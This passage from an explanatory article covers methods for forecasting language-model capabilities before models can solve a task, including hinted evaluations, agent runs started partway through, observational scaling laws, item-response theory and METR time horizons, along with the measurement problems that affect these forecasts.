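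For the other families, the forecast was the average of one based on masking and one based on truncation. It was more accurate than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. On Delphi, beyond a tenfold extrapolation, forecasts from masking were much too low and those from truncation much too high, so averaging them helped. The errors may not cancel on another family.

In the 88-point failure, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. Flat scores barely constrain such a curve, so sampling noise probably caused the error. The researchers made ten attempts at each of 60 problems, and at its true pass rate the smallest model would succeed about once in those 600 attempts. For a different experiment, they measured the same two models with 4,096 attempts per problem and found pass rates of 0.18% and 0.67%. An ordinary S-curve through those two values predicts about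 20% for the largest model, an error of 8 points instead of 88. Measuring the pass rates more precisely would therefore have improved this forecast without hints, but it took about 250,000 attempts per model.

Training several seeds per model size was as important as the hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra Delphi models so that every compute budget below the largest had three seeds, and averaged the scores at each budget. Over nine forecasts from different parts of the ladder, the mean error with logit mixing was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when each budget had one seed. Part of the reason may be that some seeds of a small model never learn a task that other seeds do learn, as happened in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues. The largest Delphi model has only one seed, so nobody knows how much its score of 25.9% depended on luck.

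### Hints that carry no information

A test can become easier without becoming more useful for forecasting. Van Adrichem and colleagues show this with a hint that simply gives the model the right answer with probability H. The accuracy is then

accuracy at level H = H + (1 − H) × accuracy without the hint

At H = 0.5, every model that scores zero without help gets exactly 50%, however close it is to learning the task. The hinted scores rise smoothly, but they add no information because they can all be calculated from the unhinted ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that for any hint whose effect depends only on the model's unhinted score, the best possible forecast from hinted scores is no better than the best forecast without them.

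Models vary in what they can do with half a worked solution. One that can carry out the remaining steps will score higher than one that can't follow the argument, even if both score zero on the original problem. A forecaster can check for this by giving the same hint to models that score the same without a hint and seeing whether their scores differ.

Logit mixing can also rank models in the wrong order. A weak model tends to be less certain about the next token, so the teacher changes its output more at the same hint level. On AIME, small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than large ones at intermediate hint levels. When a model and the teacher disagreed about the most likely token, the mixture at H = 1 favoured the teacher's token 51% of the time for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely corrected the order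 and reduced the forecast error for the largest model from 6.4 to 4.8 points. The researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

### Ranking models that score near zero

Sometimes a developer only wants to know which of several weak models is best. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. They established the true order with 4,096 attempts per problem on AIME and 1,024 on Humanity's Last Exam. They then measured how well methods that use less compute recovered that order, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

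With one attempt per problem, truncation gave a τ 0.33 higher than ordinary scores did on AIME and 0.27 higher on Humanity's Last Exam. Ordinary scores needed five or six attempts per problem to do as well. Ranking the models by their loss on the worked solutions gave a τ of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05, slightly worse than chance, on Humanity's Last Exam. Masking was less useful than truncation, and on AIME it was no better than a single attempt without a hint, because some model families gained more from it than others.

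The most useful hint level also differed between the tests. On AIME it was 0.7, and the ranking got much worse when models saw the full solution, but on Humanity's Last Exam the full solution worked best. The researchers avoided choosing a single level by spreading the hinted attempts over all of them. With a larger budget, they gave more weight to unhinted scores, which are noisier but do not favour models that are good at using hints.

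Even a perfect ranking of such low scores may reflect ability only weakly. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 2.6% and the version with 32 billion scored 2.4%, but on AIME the smaller model scored less than 1% and the larger model scored 13%. The larger model is clearly better at mathematics, so the order of such low scores on Humanity's Last Exam probably reflects something else, such as how often a model's guesses happen to be right.

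### Starting an agent partway through a task

For an agent, a hint can be the first part of a successful run. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) used such hints to try to predict which base model, with only pretraining, would become the best coding agent after post-training. The obvious benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs. Five of the six base models they ran on it scored zero. The sixth, from the Qwen family, scored 20.2%, but three of the others were better than it after post-training.

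The researchers at NVIDIA replayed successful runs by leading agents step by step. After every change to the code, they ran the task's own tests to find the decisive step, the first one after which the tests passed. They then gave each base model everything before that step and let it continue for up to three steps. The third column below gives the share of tasks from DeepSWE, a different set of coding problems, on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

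| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, from the start | DeepSWE, from just before the decisive step | SWE-bench Verified, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 45.8% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0% | 26.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.2% | 25.0% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron Super | 0% | 14.2% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0% | 2.5% | 38.8% |

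These six models rank in the same order in the last two columns. Across all ten models in the study, the rank correlation was 0.95. Yu and colleagues also tried two measures that don't require the model to act. The correlation with the final scores was 0.96 for the loss on the successful agent's decisive step, and 0.87 for accuracy in choosing that step from four options, three of which fail the tests. Scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short, self-contained programs, had a correlation of −0.39 with the final scores.

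Base models struggled partly with the format. Many continued the record of the run as prose, or invented the computer's reply, instead of issuing a command. In a small trial, writing the opening characters of a command for the model raised the share of usable commands from 27% to 50%. A model that scores zero from the start may therefore still be able to fix bugs.

The evidence comes from only ten models, and different companies post-trained them in different ways. Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and treat the correlations as indicative. As a partial check, they fine-tuned three of the base models in the same way, and the results had the expected order. More attempts did not always strengthen the correlation. When the starting points came from SWE-bench Verified itself, it fell from 0.99 with 16 attempts to 0.91 with 32 because the best models were approaching the maximum score.

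This method ranks models but doesn't predict their scores, since it uses a single amount of help and so gives no curve to extrapolate to zero help. A forecaster could create one by starting agents at several points in a run. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the other end of that range in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They gave base models only the first few steps of a reference run, none of which revealed the fix, and let them do the rest. Six base models solved between 4% and 39% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a short opening was enough to raise all of them above near-zero scores.

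Qin and colleagues also followed one model through pretraining. Its score rose from 10% to 27% during the stage when the developers first added records of agent runs to the training data and increased how much text the model could read at once. A curve fitted to the earlier checkpoints would not have accounted for either change. Hints can make a low score measurable, but the forecast still applies only if the training recipe stays the same.

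### When nobody has a solution

Each kind of help requires a person or model that can already do the task. Truncation and masking need a worked solution to every problem. Logit mixing needs a stronger model, ideally with the same tokenizer, and fine-tuning usually needs at least a few hundred solved examples. Yu and colleagues took their successful runs from some of the best agents available. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to build tests that have clear, verified solutions and that leading models don't already pass.

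A safety team may be in a better position than this suggests, because people can already have an ability that would be new to AI models. The designers of a simulated cyberattack normally know at least one way to complete it, and an expert can write down the steps. Those steps could serve as a hint even if no model has ever completed the attack.

If no solution is available but a program can check answers, the forecaster can help models by allowing repeated attempts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with pass@k, setting H to log₂ k, so that H = 0 is a single attempt and each extra unit doubles the number of attempts. The forecasts were generally better than those from an ordinary S-curve but worse than those from masking and truncation. If an attempt succeeds, the forecaster could also truncate or mask that solution to make hints for the other models.

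None of these methods works for a problem that has no known solution and that no model can solve in a practical number of attempts. The forecaster can still use hints on similar problems with known solutions, but has to assume that models will solve the unsolved problems at a similar scale.

Even where solutions exist, little data supports hinted forecasts. Of the five model families that van Adrichem and colleagues used, only Delphi is a true scaling ladder, with every model trained on the same data recipe. The other four are released products whose training may differ from size to size, so the researchers can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from their method and how much from the models. The thousandfold forecast is a single result for one ladder on grade-school mathematics, and the researchers already knew the score they were trying to predict.

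## Placing models and tasks on a shared scale

A model that scores at chance on one test may still do well on easier tests, and another developer's model may already pass the hard one. Both results give information about the part of the scaling curve that the forecaster's own models don't reach. To use them, the forecaster needs a scale for comparing different models and tasks. Pretraining loss puts models on such a scale, and hints vary the difficulty of a single task, but the methods below mostly rely on models and tasks that already exist.

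Statisticians who analyse exams use item-response theory, which estimates the ability of the people taking an exam and the difficulty of its questions together. In its simplest form,

probability of success = σ(β·(a − d))

where a is ability, d is difficulty and β sets how steeply success rises. A model's results on easy tasks reveal a. If the forecaster also knows d for a hard task, the formula predicts the success rate on that task, even if it is too low to measure. But d can't come from models that all fail the task, since their failures show only that d is high. It has to come from stronger models or from something known about the task in advance.

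### One curve for many model families

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, derived their scaling curve from models that other developers had trained. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few weighted sums of the scores, called principal components, can summarize all eight. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97%.

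Two relationships connect these components to compute and to the test being forecast:

S = θ·log C + ν

accuracy = σ(β·S + α)

S stands for the components and C for training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some recipes produce more ability from the same compute, while α and β depend on the target test and are the same for every family. In the following invented example, S is a single number and the target test has a chance level of zero.

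| Compute (FLOP) | Ability, family A | Target score, family A | Ability, family B | Target score, family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10^22 | 1 | 0.2% | 2 | 5% |
| 10^23 | 2 | 5% | 3 | 50% |
| 10^24 | 3 | 50% | 4 | 95% |

A developer who has trained family A up to 10^22 FLOP sees only failures on the target test. On ordinary benchmarks, the family's ability is 1 at 10^22 FLOP and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute, so it should reach 3 at 10^24 FLOP. Family B's results show that an ability of 3 corresponds to a score of 50% on the target test, so the developer can forecast that score for family A at 10^24 FLOP.

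Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei's group had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount used for Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model, and predicted the scores of the other 30. These predictions had a much lower mean squared error than predictions from training compute. They also published their fitted formulas, which four months later predicted the scores of 20 newer models well, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

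However, the cut-off was based on compute rather than ability, and on the arithmetic tasks so many models below it already had nearly perfect scores that the forecast would have been trivial. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its usual value for those tasks and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks that define the components. They say they could often predict where scores would climb using only models slightly above random guessing. The models had to be above it, because scores exactly at chance would not have determined α and β. The formula also assumes that scores eventually reach 100%, although early scores don't determine the ceiling.

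The method needs no training runs and doesn't require knowing how much compute each model was trained with, so it works for closed models. On two collections of agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues held out the best-performing tenth of the models, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. HumanEval had a large weight in both forecasts, which suggests that programming ability matters for agents. They also predicted how much step-by-step prompting would help stronger models on GSM8K, although Wei's group had treated that benefit as emergent. For the GSM8K prediction, a well-chosen set of 12 of the 47 models gave about the same accuracy as all of them.

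### Outside models for the Delphi forecast

Marin's forecasts for its Delphi ladder combined this approach with the ladder's own scaling law. Delphi's small models score too close to chance to fit a curve from loss to accuracy. According to marin-community, Will Held and the Marin team therefore used the ladder only to predict how the underlying probabilities would improve with compute. For multiple-choice tests, they used the log-probabilities of the options. For HumanEval and GSM8K, they used the loss on the answer in bits per byte of text, which makes models with different tokenizers easier to compare. They then converted these predictions into scores with an S-curve fitted to an outside pool of models.

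Fitting the second step to outside models avoids the near-zero GSM8K forecast that van Adrichem and colleagues got when they fitted both steps to Delphi's small models. But it assumes that an outside model and a Delphi model with the same loss on the answers have the same accuracy. This could be false if, for example, the outside models were trained on grade-school mathematics in a later stage, because Delphi's models have only been pretrained, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing.

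### How borrowed curves age

A curve that fits today's models may not fit next year's. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed after post-training. They called this score the capability boundary and fitted it with an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest level of MATH, and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

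The boundary was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next. The first period ran to June 2024, and the other three lasted three months each. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On MATH, the boundary kept moving up, so a curve fitted to older models was too low for newer ones with the same compute. The boundary for IFEval also shifted, but less.

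MATH and IFEval were also the benchmarks on which models improved most between pretraining and post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends heavily on knowledge, pretrained models were already close to the boundary. The drift may therefore come largely from better post-training, which pretraining compute doesn't measure.

The stability on the other benchmarks is less reassuring for a forecaster in the flat region, because three months is a short time and Zhang and colleagues checked each boundary only over the range of compute that both periods covered. They tested whether the boundary moves over time, but did not test whether it extends to larger models. Letting the boundary vary with compute, rather than keeping it constant, also reduced the average error in the share of models below it only modestly, from 3.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

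### Learning the curve on smaller problems

If no model can do a task, the forecaster has to extrapolate from easier tasks. Board games are well suited to testing this because a larger board makes the same game harder. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. Saved copies of the networks then played about 700 million games to establish their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from wins and losses.

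On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed at the level of random play, rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Jones described all seven curves with one formula:

- random play: rating = 570 − 270·b
- rising part: rating = 510·log₁₀ C − 430·b − 4,400
- perfect play: rating = 0

where b is the length of the board's side and C is training compute. The table gives the approximate compute at which each curve starts and stops rising, calculated from these constants.

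| Board | Rating of random play | Rise begins (FLOP) | Perfect play (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

With 10^12 FLOP, a network plays no better than random on the largest board, but the same compute is more than enough for perfect play on the smallest. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones also says that the compute needed to improve on random play rises fourfold per step, but the published constants imply that it only about doubles.

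Curves fitted to the smaller boards accurately predicted the curves for larger boards, and the error fell exponentially as Jones added boards to the fit. Flat scores on the large board alone could not support such a forecast. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago. But tasks such as fixing software lack the natural measure of difficulty that board games have.

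### Time horizons

For software tasks, METR uses the time a skilled person needs as the measure of difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures:

success rate = σ(β·log₂(h/t))

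Here t is the time people need for the task and h is the model's horizon. This is the formula from item-response theory, with log₂ h as ability and log₂ t as difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, so it can place a task on the scale before any model has solved it.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. Before its November update, METR's plot showed them doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update appeared in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, β is 0.6, and horizons double every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the earlier plot showed. A developer wants to know when models will manage tasks that take a person 32 hours. The model's current success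 rate on those tasks is σ(0.6·log₂(1/32)) = σ(−3), or about 5%.

| Months from now | 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 14.4 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Success on 32-hour tasks | 5% | 8% | 14% | 23% | 35% | 50% |

If the model made ten attempts at such tasks today, it would fail all ten about 60% of the time, but its results on shorter tasks still allow a forecast. The success rate would reach 50% after five doublings, or 18 months, and 80% after another 2.3 doublings, or about eight months.

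The slope β affects the early part of this forecast but not the date when the success rate reaches 50%. Today's rate would be 12% with β at 0.4 and 0.7% with β at 1, but either way it would reach 50% after five doublings. That date depends much more on the doubling time. At METR's original estimate of seven months, five doublings would take almost three years.

One such forecast, made in January 2026, looked too low by March. The longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra extended the trend to a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved nearly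 all the available tasks. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so horizons measured since then are not a clean test of the forecast.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

The forecast above assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), fitted to the data, so that a doubling could change difficulty by different amounts at different task lengths. The curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

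The curve was nearly straight for most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, requires a much larger gain. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But equal steps on the plot don't always represent equal gains in ability, and a forecaster can't assume that the relationship stays straight for tasks longer than those tested. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less.

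Individual tasks also depart from the curve. Suppose a particular 32-hour task is as hard for AI as a typical 256-hour one. In the example, the current success rate would be 0.8% instead of 5%, and reaching 50% would take three additional doublings, or almost 11 more months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI quickly does some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, but can fail at simple spatial reasoning.

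The human times also have errors. METR normally has about four engineers attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common for the longest tasks, which matter most for the latest models.

Timing people is also expensive, and every new benchmark needs its own study. *BRIDGE* (2026) therefore tries to predict human time from model performance. That could save a lot of work on tasks that some models solve. If every model fails a task, though, the results give only a lower limit on its difficulty, and the forecaster still has to find out how long a person would take.

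Capability indices also need at least some models to score above chance on a new benchmark before they can place it on their scale. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines scores on 59 benchmarks and currently covers 264 models. It can show how fast ability is rising, and it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the index also builds on item-response theory but doesn't tie ability to an outside measure such as human time. It can therefore include many kinds of benchmark, but its scores are harder to interpret.

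### Changing tests and missing data

Any trend on a shared scale depends on the scale staying the same, but benchmark developers keep replacing tests that models have mastered. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public record behind such trends up to 12 August 2026. One check compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its task set. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line fitted to the results on logarithmic axes would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39.

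At that slope, five doublings on the old version correspond to six on the new one. Changing the tasks would by itself shorten a doubling time of 4.3 months to 3.6 months. With only seven models, the comparison could reliably detect a departure from a slope of 1 only if it was about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models. The slope can also depend on the units. Between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, it was 1.31 for raw percentages but 0.98 after the logistic transformation used in item-response theory. Epoch AI's index lists the old and revised versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, as separate benchmarks, so their scores aren't treated as interchangeable.

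Costa's audit also found that outsiders can rarely connect a model's ability to its training compute. Of 62 selected models, only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. All 35 models with public weights had a compute estimate but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate. The sample was not a complete list of models, so these proportions may not hold more widely. A forecaster would still have to base any relationship between compute and horizon on seven models that don't represent the rest. Developers know the compute of their own models and could fill much of this gap.

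METR's version 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. Costa stresses that these results are not independent, because a flaw in the shared tasks or scoring would affect them all.

Contamination can also distort the scale. If a model was trained on questions from the easier benchmarks, its estimated ability will be too high, and so will the forecast for an unseen task. If the models used to fit the curve were trained on questions from the target test, the test will look easier than it is. Zhang and colleagues looked for inflated scores among leading models on the 2025 AIME competition and found no clear evidence of them. That result covers only one test, so a forecaster who combines dozens of benchmarks would have to check the others too.

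### Training that improves only some abilities

New training methods can also change the relative difficulty of tasks. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and all the tasks in METR's original study could be scored automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers. If a new method raises time horizons only on checkable tasks, extrapolating the trend will predict dates that are too early for other tasks.

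METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations for one task, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Every method in this section is harder to apply to a task that needs an ability no easier task uses. Jones found no sudden jumps as the boards grew, but a 9×9 game of Hex has the same rules as a 3×3 one, and Jones says the smoothness may be specific to Hex. Similarly, the components that Ruan and colleagues extracted can reflect only differences that show up in the eight benchmarks.

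Suppose a model's general ability would give it a 50% chance of completing a task, but the task also requires a separate skill that the model has a 10% chance of having learned. If the two are independent, the model's chance of success is 5%, and improving its general ability can raise that to at most 10%. Any further increase requires progress on the separate skill, which none of the easier tasks measure. When every model fails, as with METR's request for new evaluations, the scores alone don't show whether the task is simply harder on the same scale or depends on something the scale doesn't measure.
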